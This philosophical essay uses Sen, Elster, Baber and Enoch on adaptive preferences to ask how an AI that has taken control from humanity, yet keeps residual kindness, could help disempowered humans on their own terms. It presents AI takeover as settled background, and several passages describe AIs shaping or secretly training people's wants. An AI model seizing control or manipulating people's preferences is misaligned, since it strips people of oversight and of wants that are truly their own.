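# Adaptive preferences of disempowered humans and kindness on their own terms

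## The question and the terms it uses

An adaptive preference is a want that a person forms or changes because the alternatives are out of reach. The term comes from the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster. Economists and philosophers have used it mainly in debates about poverty and the position of women, since people who have lived with very little for a long time sometimes report that they are content with it. The same problem arises in a more speculative case, where AI systems take control of the future from humanity but still care a little about the survivors and try to help them on their own terms. By then, those people may want less than they would have if they had kept their power. An AI that gives them what they ask for might be respecting them, or it might be reinforcing a loss they no longer notice. The central question is whether a helper can correct for adaptation without substituting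 its own standard of a good human life.

### The scenario

The scenario starts after control has passed to AI systems. They now make the decisions that matter in the long run, such as how to use land and energy, what to build and which risks to accept, and people can no longer overrule them. The people who live under these systems are *disempowered humans*, meaning that they no longer control the decisions that shape their collective future. They may still live in comfort and have wide personal liberty. A disempowered person may choose her friends, work and religion but have no means of changing the arrangement under which she lives.

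Here, "the AI" means whatever collection of systems is in charge. Most of what it does serves aims that have little to do with people, but it also has a small concern for the people who exist, called *residual kindness*, so it spends a tiny share of its resources on them. If the AI commands far more than today's whole economy, a tiny share could still feed, house and heal everyone.

Some researchers expect kindness of this sort because developers train AI systems on human writing, which contains a good deal of ordinary decency, and because sparing people would take so little of a very powerful AI's resources. Others doubt it because training might leave an AI with aims unrelated to anything human, competition between AI systems might eliminate any use of resources that brings no advantage, or a learned concern for "people" might turn into something that no actual person would recognise as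 care. The AI alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Nate Soares have argued the point at length. The problem of adaptive preferences arises only if the hopeful side is at least partly right.

Kindness could also take a form that its recipients would reject. A conscientious zookeeper, for example, is kind to the animals by the keeper's own standard. *Kindness on people's own terms* means help guided by what the recipients want or value, not by the helper's idea of their good. The literature on deprivation gives reasons to distrust the most obvious guide to such help, people's *present wants* (what they now ask for, choose or say they are content with).

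### Functionings and capabilities

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen set out many of those reasons in *The Standard of Living* (1985). He examined the three things economists have meant by "utility", which are pleasure, the fulfilment of desire, and choice. He asked whether each could be what makes a life go well or, failing that, a sound way to value the things that do. He concluded that none of them works well in either role.

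Sen objected to judging how well someone is doing by happiness alone. He gave the case of a person who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but whom religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has made satisfied with his life. Sen found it unbelievable that this person is doing well just because he is satisfied. Happiness is one valuable thing among others, and a person can still value what he has learnt to be happy without.

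A formal example in the same lectures, which Sen states for bundles of goods, shows how contentment and ranking can come apart. Transposed to the present subject, it goes as follows. A woman ranks a life with a say in public affairs (S) above a life of comfortable care (C), both when she is young and when she is old. With age she has become easier to please. Her levels of satisfaction could then run in this order, from highest to lowest:

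S when old > C when old > S when young > C when young

If she had S in her youth and has C now, she is more satisfied than she was. Someone who tracked only her satisfaction would record an improvement, even though she has lost the life she ranks higher at both ages.

Desire is no better as a measure, and Sen's argument for this bears most directly on disempowered humans. People defeated by life lose the courage to desire what others desire with easy confidence, and they come to terms with inequality by "bringing desires in line with feasibilities". If such a person does not ask for something, this may be because she lacks hope and fears disappointment, and she may still value it. Sen accepted desires as evidence of what a person values, but objected to treating their strength as the measure of it.

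Sen treated the problem as a practical one in an address that The New York Review of Books printed in June 1990. Comparisons of death rates, illness, hospital care and nutrition in India showed that women, especially in the countryside, fared systematically worse than men. Defenders of the existing order replied that rural women did not envy men or pine for reform. Sen granted that this was largely correct as a description. His second example was literacy. In the 1981 census, only 41 percent of Indian adults and 28 percent of women could read, and one common excuse was that illiterate people were not acutely unhappy about it. In both cases Sen disputed what the lack of discontent means. He argued that women in rural India were less free than men to do various things, and that nothing in history suggests they will not value more freedom once they experience it. Much of his argument depends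 on this sweeping appeal to history, because it is a claim about what the women would want under conditions they had not yet experienced.

Sen proposed looking at what people can do and be, rather than at utility. A *functioning* is something that a person actually does or is, such as being well fed or taking part in public life. A *capability* is the real freedom to achieve a functioning, whether or not the person uses it. A freedom that exists only on paper does not count. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011), a woman has the legal right to vote but lacks the capability, because the nearest polling station is 200 kilometres away and she has no transport. Another woman, who lives beside the station and stays at home on election day, has the capability but not the functioning. It also matters which functionings a person can have together.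 A poor single parent may be able to hold a job or look after her children properly, but not both.

The standard illustration of why one needs both "functioning" and "capability" compares fasting with starving. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (Ratti and Graves, 2025) uses it in applying Sen's ideas to medical AI. A person who fasts and a person who starves may be in the same nutritional state, and so look alike on a list of functionings, but the one who fasts could eat. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen’s Capability Approach*, an evaluation therefore has to consider both what people achieve and the effective freedom they have. The example also applies to power. Someone who leaves government to others when she could take part resembles the person who fasts, and someone who has never had the opportunity resembles the one who starves, even if both spend their days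 in the same way and say they are content.

### The fox and the grapes

Elster took his account of adaptation from the fable of a fox who cannot reach some ripe grapes and declares them too green to eat. Elster (2016), in *Sour grapes*, a chapter first published in 1983, used the fable to question utilitarianism, which judges social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. He asked why want satisfaction should be the criterion if the wants themselves may come from a process that settles the choice in advance. The fox loses nothing by utilitarian standards when someone keeps the grapes from him, since he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he is convinced he will not get them, so Elster argued that his preferences can hardly justify excluding him. According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Elster held that this process happens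 below the level of conscious thought, as a reaction to the pain of wanting what one cannot have.

Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, disputes that the fox's preferences changed at all. Baber distinguishes desire, which Elster understood as a felt craving, from preference, which is a disposition to choose one thing over another given adequate information. People can be mistaken about their own preferences. If the fox would jump for the grapes as soon as they came within reach, he preferred them all along. Baber ranks the fox's preferences with grapes and no frustration first, no grapes and no frustration second, and no grapes and frustration last. By talking himself out of the craving, the fox moves from the last outcome to the second, which is the best he can do while the grapes are out of reach but still worse than having them.

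Baber's reply removes part of the difficulty, because a helper who considers what people would choose, and not only what they yearn for, has a reason to lower the grapes. But the reply works only if the fox would take the grapes once he could reach them. If the trellis falls and he walks past them, either he still believes they are sour and needs information, or his ranking itself has changed and Elster's question still applies. Baber concedes that genuine adaptive preferences exist but doubts that they are as common as writers on development suppose.

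### A community and its three arrangements

In an invented example, a community of a few thousand people has lived for decades under an AI with residual kindness. Only the oldest members remember life before the AI. The AI is willing to spend its small budget on them in any of three ways.

- **Full care.** The AI supplies food, housing, medicine and entertainment to a high standard. It makes every decision of consequence, and the members have no say.
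- **A council.** The members elect a body with limited local powers, for instance over schools and common land. The AI decides everything else.
- **Self-rule.** The AI provides the education that governing a community requires, and the members then take all the community's decisions themselves. The risk is real: they may manage their harvests or their quarrels badly, and people may suffer for it.

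When the AI asks the members which arrangement they want, they say full care.

Their *option set*, meaning the alternatives they can really choose among, may not contain all three arrangements, though it seems to. For people who have never governed anything, an offer of self-rule may be like the vote held by the woman who lives 200 kilometres from the polling station, which is why the self-rule arrangement includes education. The members may also not believe the offer, after decades with an AI that decided everything. If they do believe it and still turn it down, they are like the fox who walks past the grapes after the trellis has fallen, and an observer cannot tell whether they have judged self-rule correctly.

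They may well have. People could die under self-rule, and preferring one's children's safety to a seat in an assembly is no sign of a damaged mind. Sen's lectures contain a rule for comparing lives, the dominance partial ordering, which ranks one life above another if it has more of some valuable thing and no less of any other. The rule is hard to dispute, but it cannot rank the options here, because full care offers more safety than self-rule, and self-rule offers more education and more say. The council offers less safety than full care and less education and say than self-rule. To rank the three, someone has to decide how much safety a given amount of say is worth. The members have their own weights, but decades without a say may have set them.

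Full care is also safe only as long as the AI's good will lasts. Sen's 1990 address in The New York Review of Books explains why famines stopped in India only after independence, although officials had already written procedures in 1880 for preventing them. Elections, opposition parties and a free press pressured governments to act quickly. The community has no comparable way to pressure its AI. How much this matters depends on how stable the AI's concern is, and an AI whose aims never drift might not need such pressure.

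### The dilemma

If the AI grants the members' want for full care, it may be treating an effect of their powerlessness as a reason to keep them powerless. If it imposes a council or self-rule instead, it acts on a view of their good that they have told it they do not share, and its help is no longer on their own terms. The AI's history with the community makes the problem worse, because an AI that has run a community for decades has shaped its members' wants, even if it never meant to. According to *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a paper on how AI systems influence the preferences they serve, an AI that merely satisfies expressed preferences looks the same whether it respects people's agency or has obtained their compliance by shaping what they want. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) raises the further possibility that an AI follows a person's stated aim while narrowing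 her capacity to revise it.

The dilemma combines two questions. The first is whether the members' desire for full care is a poor guide to what they value. The second is whether, if the AI finds that it is, the AI can correct for this only by applying a standard of its own. A yes to one does not imply a yes to the other. For example, a doctor who learns that a patient refused an operation because of a false rumour has good reason to distrust the refusal, but she can correct the mistake by telling the patient the truth, without any theory of how the patient should live.

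The members' case may differ from the patient's, because their want need not rest on a single false belief. Calling a want shrunken requires some baseline to compare it with. Sen could use death rates and hospital records, since almost nobody disputes that early death and untreated illness are bad. But reasonable people disagree about whether someone with a long, healthy and pleasant life is deprived if they have no say in collective decisions. Appealing to capabilities does not settle this, because not every capability is worth having. Ratti and Graves point out that the capability to become a hitman adds nothing to human flourishing. Someone has to select the capabilities that count. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum did so with a list of ten, and such a list is a *standard of flourishing*, a stated view of what a good or decent human life contains. When the helper sets the standard, it is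 benefactor-defined. If the AI needs such a standard even to recognise that the members' wants have shrunk, it is relying on its own idea of a good life before it has corrected anything.

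## How people's wants shrink to fit their circumstances

Decades without a say could have led the community to ask for full care in several ways. The members may have stopped minding having no say. They may think that self-rule is impossible, or that it would go worse than it really would. Or they may prefer full care to self-rule even with an accurate picture of both. The AI gets the same request in each case, but only in the last can it treat the request as evidence of how the members would rank the options.

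At least three things can adapt. *Satisfaction* is how content a person feels with what she has. *Belief* here means what she thinks she could have and what she thinks having it would be like. Her *ranking* is how she would order the options if all were open to her and she knew what each involved. Any of these can change without the others. In Sen's example of the woman who grows easier to please with age, her satisfaction adapts but her ranking does not.

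Sen (1987), in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, listed conditions that can keep a deprived group quiet. Its members may be used to inequality, not know that society could change, have lost hope, or accept the established order as legitimate. Writers on adaptation have described processes that could produce each condition, and these processes differ in where they start and what they change.

### Sour grapes and character planning

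In *Sour grapes*, the process starts with a frustrated want and eases the frustration without the person deciding anything. As the example of the fox who walks past the fallen grapes showed, it may change what a person believes about an option or how they rank their options. Writers use "sour grapes" for both, but a changed ranking is much harder for a helper to deal with because information does not undo it.

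Suppose that one of the oldest members of the community once sat on a town council. She missed the work after the AI took over, but she could not return to it. Twenty years later she remembers the meetings as petty and dull. If they were absorbing, her memory has adapted, and old minutes or a former colleague might correct it. If she remembers them accurately but no longer cares for such work, her ranking has adapted. She is more content in either case, so the AI cannot tell from her contentment which has happened.

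A person can also work deliberately to get rid of a want she sees is hopeless, as Stoics and Buddhists have long tried to do. Elster calls this character planning. The starting point and the relief may be the same as in sour grapes, but she knows about the change and chose it. Baber reports that Elster thinks this is better because a character planner acts as a rational and autonomous agent and a self-deceiver does not. Baber disagrees. For a utilitarian who cares about satisfying preferences, autonomy has value only as a means to that, and self-deception may be the more efficient way to avoid frustration because it takes less work than self-discipline.

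In the book's *Preface and acknowledgements*, Elster admits that he had earlier been too enthusiastic about the idea that people can choose their own character. He had since concluded that some states are essentially by-products, which come about through doing something else and can't be reached by aiming at them. Indifference may be one of these, because someone who tries every day not to care about being passed over keeps the matter in mind every day. If so, genuine character planning may be rarer than people's accounts of themselves suggest, and some who say they have made their peace with losing influence may be describing a change they did not choose as if they had chosen it.

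The difference still has some practical use. If a member can say when and why she gave up politics, others can examine her reason. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has an account of which of these processes undermine a person's consent, but to apply it a helper first has to find out which process took place, and the want itself doesn't show this.

### Lowered aspirations

People can lower their expectations without ever having wanted something and lost it. Baber discusses Jayamma, a woman from Nussbaum's fieldwork in India who hauled bricks at a kiln. Women there earned less than men for heavier work and had no chance of promotion, but Jayamma neither complained nor spent energy being upset about it. Nussbaum thought that Jayamma seemed to lack a sense of herself as a person with rights that others could violate. Baber calls this speculation, and objects that Nussbaum never discussed rights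 or personhood with her. On Baber's reading, Jayamma judged her prospects by how things go for women in her position and concluded, probably accurately, that she had no chance of a better job. She would still have taken one eagerly, but she kept her frustration down because it would have done her no good.

The economist Debraj Ray turned this way of forecasting into a general account. People draw their aspirations from the lives of those they regard as similar to themselves, a group he calls the aspirations window. The gap between the life a person aspires to and the life she has drives her effort. If everyone in her window lives as she does, she has nothing to strive for. If they live so much better that no effort of hers would close the gap, she may also give up. Effort is greatest when the gap is moderate. The anthropologist Arjun Appadurai argued that aspiring also takes practice. Poor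 people have fewer chances than richer people to try things, see which steps lead where, and pass on what they learn, so they may hold the same general hopes as anyone else but have little idea how to achieve them.

On both accounts the change begins with a belief, and acting on that belief can produce evidence for it. Jayamma is right that women like her do not get better jobs. Part of the reason may be that they all reasonably expect to fail and do not try, so none of them sees a counterexample. They can all reason well from what they see and still, as a group, underestimate what they could do.

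It is hard to tell, even afterwards, whether people had come to prefer what they had or only believed they couldn't get anything better. Nussbaum talked with severely malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh whose village had no reliable clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about it, but after a government consciousness-raising programme they were protesting to the local government and asking for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. Nussbaum thought the programme had challenged entrenched preferences, while Baber thinks it told rational people what was available. The protests fit both interpretations. To choose between them, someone would have had to offer the women clean water before the programme began and see whether they took it.

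In the invented community, nobody in the young members' window governs anything, so they have never seen a person like themselves chair a meeting that mattered, lose a vote, or correct a bad decision about the harvest. Experimenters have tried to widen the aspirations of poor farmers by showing them films about people from similar backgrounds who had got ahead, but this community has nobody who governs to put in such a film. The oldest members could describe examples from memory for as long as they live.

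### Habituation of feeling

Habituation requires only a lasting condition, not a frustrated want or a forecast. A person's strong reaction to the condition fades with time, and her mood returns some way towards what it was. Her beliefs and her ranking of her options may not change at all. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, quoted in *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data* (Clark, D'Ambrosio and Ghislandi, 2014), compared this to touch. The same object feels hot or cold depending on the temperature to which the hand has adapted, and they thought that health, prestige and wealth work the same way.

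Sen describes people in long hardship more sympathetically, as taking pleasure in small mercies rather than weeping all the time. Getting used to hardship therefore often helps them, even though the hardship remains.

In all research on this, changes in how people rate their lives are hard to interpret. When a person rates her life 4 out of 10 after a disaster and 7 some years later, she may feel better, or she may feel as bad as before and have changed what she means by 7. Clark and colleagues separate the two possibilities and note that Kahneman called the first the hedonic treadmill and the second the satisfaction treadmill. Studies of people who become disabled have the same problem, and outsiders also often misjudge how bad the condition is.

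### Taking over the norms of those in charge

Deprived people may also come to accept an unequal order as legitimate and help maintain it, which, according to Sen, is often how such orders survive. He gives the example of a typical rural Indian woman who, if asked about her personal welfare, may find the question unintelligible or answer by describing her family's welfare. Some anthropologists had concluded that the notion of personal welfare does not apply in such a society. Sen replied that hunger and illness harm her whether or not she has a concept for the harm, and that such views change quickly when women take paid work or enter politics.

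This process affects how people rank their options more directly than the others described here. The woman may know that the family could divide its food equally, and may not be especially content with her portion. She ranks the unequal division first because she thinks it is right. The case is difficult because people also have good reasons to value devotion to their families. Sen allows for this by distinguishing a person's well-being from her agency, which covers all her goals, including those that leave her worse off. The woman's sense of duty counts as part of her agency, but it is poor evidence of how well she is doing.

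Sen then showed how such norms affect the share a person gets. He started from John Nash's model of bargaining, in which two people both gain by cooperating but disagree about how to divide the gains. Each has a breakdown position, which is what that person would have if cooperation failed. Nash's solution is the division that maximizes the product of the two people's gains over their breakdown positions. Sen argued that the outcome also depends on how people perceive their interests. If one of them values her own well-being less, she will tend to get a worse deal.

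Some invented numbers show how strong the effect can be. A couple has 10 units of goods to divide, and each would have 2 if they parted. When both care only about their own shares, Nash's solution gives them 5 each, because (5 − 2) × (5 − 2) = 9 is the largest product available. Now suppose that the wife has learnt to count every unit her husband receives as worth half a unit to herself, while he counts only his own. If she receives *x* units, the division is worth *x* + ½(10 − *x*) to her, and breakdown is worth 2 + ½ × 2 = 3. The product to maximise becomes

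(2 + ½*x*) × (8 − *x*)

which is largest when *x* = 2. She now gets 2 units and he gets 8. In goods she is no better off than she would be alone, yet by her own reckoning she has gained 3, since she takes satisfaction in his share.

Sen committed himself only to the direction of the effect, not to Nash's formula. He added that people also do worse in a bargain if they would be worse off should it collapse, or if others see them as contributing less. Disempowered humans would be badly placed on all three counts, since they would depend on the AI for food and medicine and would add little to what it produces. An AI with residual kindness may not bargain with them at all, because it needs nothing from them. But if it allocates help according to what people say they care about, those who have learnt to say they care about little will still receive little.

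### What people report about their health

Health is useful for studying adaptation because researchers can sometimes compare what people say about their health with what doctors or death registers record. Sen's best-known example is a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as ill or indifferent, but hardly any of the widows did. Widows had, if anything, a weaker claim on food and medical care, so Sen took their answers as a sign that they had come to expect little, rather than a sign of better health.

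The survey is suggestive but weak evidence on its own. It included no medical examinations to check the answers against. Widowers could also remarry more easily than widows, so the men who remained widowed may have been older or sicker than the women. It is also unclear from the answers whether the widows had stopped noticing their ailments (habituation), noticed them but thought them normal (a lowered belief about what health is like), or thought it improper for a widow to complain (a norm).

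Sen returned to the subject in *Health* (2002), a short article in the medical journal BMJ, with data on whole populations. The Indian state of Kerala had nearly universal literacy among the young and the country's highest life expectancy, about 74 years. It also had by far the highest rate of reported illness. Bihar, with poor schools and clinics and low life expectancy, was among the states that reported the least. Ranking Indian states by how little illness they reported gave almost the reverse of ranking them by life expectancy, both within age groups and overall. Americans reported even more illness than Keralans, disease by disease. Judged by self-reports alone, Bihar would be healthiest, followed by Kerala and then the United States.

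Sen attributed this to what people believe about illness. A person who grows up among many diseases and few doctors may think a treatable symptom is a natural state of the body, while someone with schooling and a nearby clinic recognizes the condition and knows it can be treated. He treated patients as the authority on their own pain, though, because a person who feels pain has pain. *Health* is therefore evidence that people misjudge what is normal and what is avoidable, but it does not show that the people of Bihar feel well when they are ill.

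The pattern has lasted. *Morbidity transition at the national and sub-national level and their determinants* gives the rate of reported illness per thousand people in successive national surveys.

| | 1995 | 2004 | 2014 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kerala | 112 | 266 | 370 | 294 |
| All India | 56 | 95 | 106 | 79 |
| Kerala as a multiple of all India | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 3.7 |

Keralans reported illness more than twice as often in 2004 as in 1995. Actual illness is unlikely to have risen that much, so better diagnosis and greater awareness probably account for some of the rise. Longer lives also account for some of it, because people develop chronic diseases as they age, and good care keeps alive patients who elsewhere would have died and so not been surveyed. Comparing people of the same age removes only part of this effect.

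Subramanian, Subramanyam and colleagues doubted that the comparison of states showed anything about poor people as individuals. If deprivation dulls the perception of illness, they reasoned, then the least advantaged people in a population should report less illness than the most advantaged. They tested this in *Are self-reports of health and morbidities in developing countries misleading?* (2009), using nationally representative Indian surveys from 1995–96, 1998–99 and 2004. People with no education reported worse health than people with the most education on all four measures: any reported illness, sickness in the last 15 days, sickness in the past year, and a poor rating of one's own health. The team concluded that self-reports should be treated less dismissively.

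A later study, *Self-reported health assessments in the 2002 World Health Survey* by Subramanian, Huijts and Avendano, extended the result beyond India. The odds of reporting poor health were about 2.3 times as high for the least educated fifth of people as for the most educated fifth. The gap appeared in low-, middle- and high-income countries.

These studies refute the claim that deprived people as a rule fail to notice or admit that they are ill, but they are compatible with the weaker claim that deprived people under-report some of their illness. Suppose that 40 in every 100 uneducated people are ill and 30 say so, while 20 in every 100 educated people are ill and all 20 say so. The uneducated would report more illness, as Subramanian and colleagues found, but the survey would still miss a quarter of their illness. To detect this, researchers need a measure of health that does not depend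 on people's own judgement.

*Does Reporting Heterogeneity Bias the Measurement of Health Disparities?* cites work showing that the gap between rich and poor tends to be wider in malnutrition and mortality than in self-assessed health. *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India* compares Indians' own reports with diagnostic tests and finds that far fewer people report hypertension or lung disease than test positive for them. These findings are ambiguous as evidence of adaptation. High blood pressure usually causes no symptoms, so a man with the condition who has never been tested fails to report it because he doesn't know he has it, not because he has adapted to it.

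The surveys also disagree about who reports more illness. *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?* starts from findings that wealthier Indians report more illness than poorer ones, although they die at lower rates. That conflicts with the pattern by education. The wording of the questions may explain part of this, because answers to "do you have any of these conditions?" depend more on diagnosis than answers to "how is your health?" do. Together, the health studies support Sen's claim that people without schooling and doctors miss illnesses others would recognise, but they give little support to the idea that the poor are generally resigned to feeling ill.

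### What happens to people who become poor

Clark and colleagues studied life satisfaction using the German Socio-Economic Panel, which interviews the same households every year. Their data contained about 438,000 observations of almost 54,000 people between 1985 and 2012. Each person rated her satisfaction with life from 0 to 10, and she counted as poor if her household's income, adjusted for its size, was below 60 percent of the national median. The study compared each person with herself in other years, so a naturally cheerful temperament or a habit of giving high scores could not distort the result.

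Poverty made people less satisfied. People just below the poverty line scored 0.138 points lower than when they were not poor, a drop about the size of the gain from marrying. At half the poverty line, the drop was about 0.35 points, as large as the drop after a separation.

The study tested for adaptation using 8,115 first spells of poverty whose beginning could be observed, grouping people by how long they had been poor. If people adapt, the loss of satisfaction should shrink over time. It stayed between roughly 0.2 and 0.3 points at every duration, from the first year to the fifth and beyond. Among men, the only significant changes were for the worse. Women who had been poor for five years or more did recover somewhat, but the effect came from those who were 60 or over when they became poor, and the study suggests that widowhood may explain it.

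They then checked whether their method had produced the result. People might have adjusted while their poverty deepened, with one effect offsetting the other, but the result did not change when the researchers allowed for the depth of poverty. Resilient people might have escaped poverty early and left the unhappy behind, but the pattern was the same without the short spells. A poverty line fixed in real terms gave practically the same answer. The Review of Economics and Statistics published a version of the study in 2016 with the same main finding.

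This is strong evidence against the view that people get used to whatever happens to them. It is less informative about lifelong deprivation. Clark and colleagues could tell how long a spell of poverty had lasted only if they saw it begin, so they left everyone who was already poor when first interviewed out of the duration analysis. They also compared each person with herself over time, which leaves out any adjustment that was complete before the first interview. The people Sen wrote about were mostly born into their situation, whereas these subjects had lost a better income in a rich country with a welfare state, and few of them stayed poor for long. Of about 4,600 entries into poverty among women, fewer than 300 lasted five years.

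The German data measure only satisfaction, so they cannot show whether the poor had lowered their estimates of what they could earn or had changed how they ranked different lives. Clark and colleagues cite a study of the same panel by the economist Rafael Di Tella and co-authors, which found that people's satisfaction adapts completely to changes in income within four years, but found no adaptation to changes in occupational status. The two results on income may differ because falls into poverty are a small minority of all income changes.

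### Losing political power

Which of these processes could follow a loss of political power probably depends on whether a person remembers having any. Sour grapes and character planning both require that a person wanted something she can no longer have, so they would mainly affect people who lived through the change. Many of them may never have cared much about politics and would have little to adapt to. For the rest, the German results suggest that discontent could last for years. The finding on occupational status also suggests this, because political power is more like social standing than like income. If an AI asked this generation what they wanted soon after taking control, their answers might reflect wants that had adapted little to the loss.

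Their children would have no loss to get over, and would form their aspirations from the lives around them, in which nobody decides anything important. They would also learn whatever justification comes with the arrangement, for instance that people used to start wars and the AI does not. That justification could be true, which would make the resulting norm harder to dislodge and harder to call a mistake. People would then adapt mostly through their beliefs and norms, and a life satisfaction survey like the German one would miss this, because there would be no earlier, better year to compare with the present.

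Both generations could get used to having no say, but comfort may leave them less to get used to. Widows after a famine and people below a poverty line had daily reminders of what they lacked. Someone under full care has enough to eat, good doctors and plenty to do, so having no say may rarely cause her discomfort. She could report high satisfaction without having adapted at all.

No population has yet lost power to an AI, so there are no data on people who have. The closest human cases, such as conquest or the removal of voting rights, usually brought violence or poverty too, which makes the effect of losing power hard to isolate.

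## When an adapted want stops being the person's own

Even if the AI has learnt that the members' want for full care adapted to decades without a say, that alone does not settle whether to discount it. Almost everyone comes to like some of what is within reach and loses interest in some of what isn't, and others still treat those wants as the person's own. Several philosophers have therefore looked in a want's history for something that separates ordinary adaptation from the kind that gives others reason to doubt the want. If they have found it, an AI might be able to discount some wants without comparing them with any picture of a good life.

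A want can be irrational because the person adopted it for bad reasons. It can also have what the philosopher Natalie Stoljar calls an *autonomy deficit*, a feature of the want or its history that makes it less than fully the person's own. In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, Enoch (2020) argues that an adaptive preference can be irrational and still belong entirely to the person who has it.

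### Wants that only look adaptive

Enoch first sets aside cases that only resemble adaptation. In one example, a teenager ranks composing great music first, philosophy second and law third. She finds that she lacks the talent for composing and takes up philosophy. If she still thinks composing would have been better, she has taken her second choice without changing her ranking. Her preference is adaptive in Enoch's sense only if she comes to prefer philosophy to composing, so that she would now choose it even if she could be a great composer.

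Enoch also excludes preferences that respond to how hard or dangerous an option is to get. A fox who could reach the grapes only by an exhausting or dangerous climb might sensibly give them up while still thinking them sweet. Enoch excludes preferences based on false beliefs too, unless the person acquired the belief because the option was out of reach, as the fox does when he decides that the grapes are sour. For Enoch, an adaptive preference is one that a person forms or revises among the same options in light of what is feasible, when the facts about feasibility do not themselves make an option better or worse.

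This definition excludes many cases. Enoch applies it to women who entered polygamous marriages in Mormon communities. John Stuart Mill denounced the practice but opposed forcible state intervention because the women took part voluntarily. Enoch asks what each woman preferred the marriage to. If she preferred being a third wife to staying single in that community, she may only have been choosing her best available option. If she would have preferred it even to life in a more equal society that was really open to her, her preference looks adaptive. If she stayed because she would have lost too much by leaving, she was weighing that loss, even if it was unjust that she faced it.

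The members of the invented community prefer full care to a council and to self-rule. The AI has not asked them about other arrangements, such as governing themselves while keeping the AI's medicine. A member who would choose that, but assumes the AI would never allow it, is like the teenager who settles for philosophy. Another member picks full care because of a drawback she sees in self-rule, which is that children would die. Neither has an adaptive preference in Enoch's sense, however long she has lived under the AI. Baber, who doubts that deprived people's rankings often change, would expect many members to be like these two.

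The AI may still be at fault for offering so few options. Enoch points out that people consent to one thing rather than another, so a person who picks the best of several bad options has not consented to having only those options. If somebody had wrongly denied the teenager a musical career, her choice of philosophy over law would not excuse that. Likewise, by choosing full care over a council, the members permit the AI to provide it, but they don't approve the AI's decision about which arrangements to offer. Enoch also insists that outsiders should not take away a person's best remaining option because her choice was constrained, since that would harm her again without addressing the cause. The AI should therefore give members like these two full care now and treat the short list of options as a separate problem.

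### Irrational, and still one's own

Enoch thinks that true adaptive preferences, as opposed to cases that only resemble them, are often irrational in one respect. Good reasons to want something usually concern the thing itself. The philosopher Derek Parfit called these object-given reasons and contrasted them with state-given reasons, which concern the benefits of being in a state of mind. If someone offers a person a fortune to believe that the number of stars is even, she has a reason to get herself to believe it, but the offer gives her no evidence about the stars. Similarly, the teenager would be happier if she stopped preferring music, but that has no bearing on which career is better.

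This kind of adaptation therefore depends on how hard it is to keep wanting something, not on whether the thing is worth wanting. This limits what an AI can learn from it. If a member of the community stopped caring about public life because caring had become painful, her indifference isn't evidence that public life is dull or worthless. A woman who had tried governing and found it tedious would give the AI better evidence, even if both women now made the same request.

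Enoch does not think badly of people who adapt. He grants that a person living under oppression may need to convince herself that she wants the life she has, and that this can be an important means of survival. Anyone designing human minds, he adds, might have strong reasons to build in such a mechanism. He acknowledges that philosophers disagree about whether state-given reasons are always the wrong kind of reason for a preference, so some adaptive preferences may turn out to be fully rational.

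Irrationality doesn't settle whether a want is the person's own, because people hold many preferences of their own for poor reasons. Enoch illustrates this with consent. Suppose the music lover has talked herself out of music and lets a friend take her instruments. The friend hasn't stolen them, and if the state forbade the gift, both of them could complain. Now suppose she talked herself out of music because somebody had kept her from musical opportunities or lied to her about her talent. Her reasoning has the same flaw as before, but Enoch thinks her permission may now lack the full force of consent because of how she was treated.

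An AI that refused full care to a member merely because she had made herself indifferent to politics would be making the mistake Enoch warns against. The same rule would let it override a large share of anyone's wants. Still, Enoch thinks that when a preference disappears, others can lose one kind of reason to provide what was wanted. If the fox no longer wants the grapes, nobody has a reason *based on his preferences* to fetch them, even if he would enjoy them. Enoch is unsure whether this generalises. If it does, an AI that wanted to offer self-rule to someone who had lost interest in it would need another reason, such as the likelihood that she would come to value it.

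### Injustice in a want's history

Enoch distinguishes two values that people call autonomy. A person has *sovereignty* over a matter if she has the last word on it, and *nonalienation* if the matter goes according to her own deep commitments. A woman who has adapted to wanting little still decides what to ask for, so she keeps her sovereignty. But she may lack nonalienation, because if someone else's wrongdoing produced her commitments, they may not be hers in the way that makes living by them valuable.

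Enoch's central case is a young woman in a conservative society who goes hungry so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need. He draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt for an account in which a desire is a person's own if she also wants to have it and to act on it. This woman may meet that condition. Enoch finds it implausible that she becomes more autonomous as her inner resistance disappears, so harmony among a person's desires cannot be enough to make them her own.

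Other philosophers look at content, meaning what the want is for. Khader defines adaptive preferences partly by content, as wants that conflict with objective values and arise from bad circumstances. Enoch gives three reasons why content alone cannot explain the deficit. First, a woman could make the same sacrifice out of love in a place where nobody expected it, and the choice would be hers. Second, if someone used unjust means to replace a person's bad preferences with good ones, the new preferences would still not be fully that person's own. By that reasoning, an AI that secretly trained the members to love self-government would leave them with an autonomy deficit too. Third, the hungry woman's case is persuasive largely because of the oppressive society around her, which suggests looking at the history of her preference rather than its content.

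Enoch proposes that a preference is nonautonomous if unjust conditions shaped it in the appropriate way, even if the person endorses it. He defines unjust conditions as "conditions that violate the rights or entitlements of the relevant agent".

Enoch explains "in the appropriate way" partly by example. A kidnapper holds a man for years in a room that happens to contain a piano, and the man comes to love playing it. That love is his own because it did not depend on the kidnapping being unjust. The injustice must also be one that the person herself suffered. It counts even if other considerations justified it overall, but it cannot consist merely in the damage to her autonomy that Enoch is trying to explain, because that would make the account circular. The autonomy deficit grows with the seriousness of the injustice and with how large a part it played in causing the preference.

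Enoch offers only a necessary condition for autonomy, so a want that no injustice shaped can still fall short of autonomy for another reason, such as a false belief or a conflict with the person's higher aims. A person can also make a preference shaped by injustice her own by later endorsing it autonomously, perhaps after she understands what was wrong with its history. The motives for that endorsement must not themselves be shaped by injustice. Enoch admits that he has no full theory of when such endorsement succeeds.

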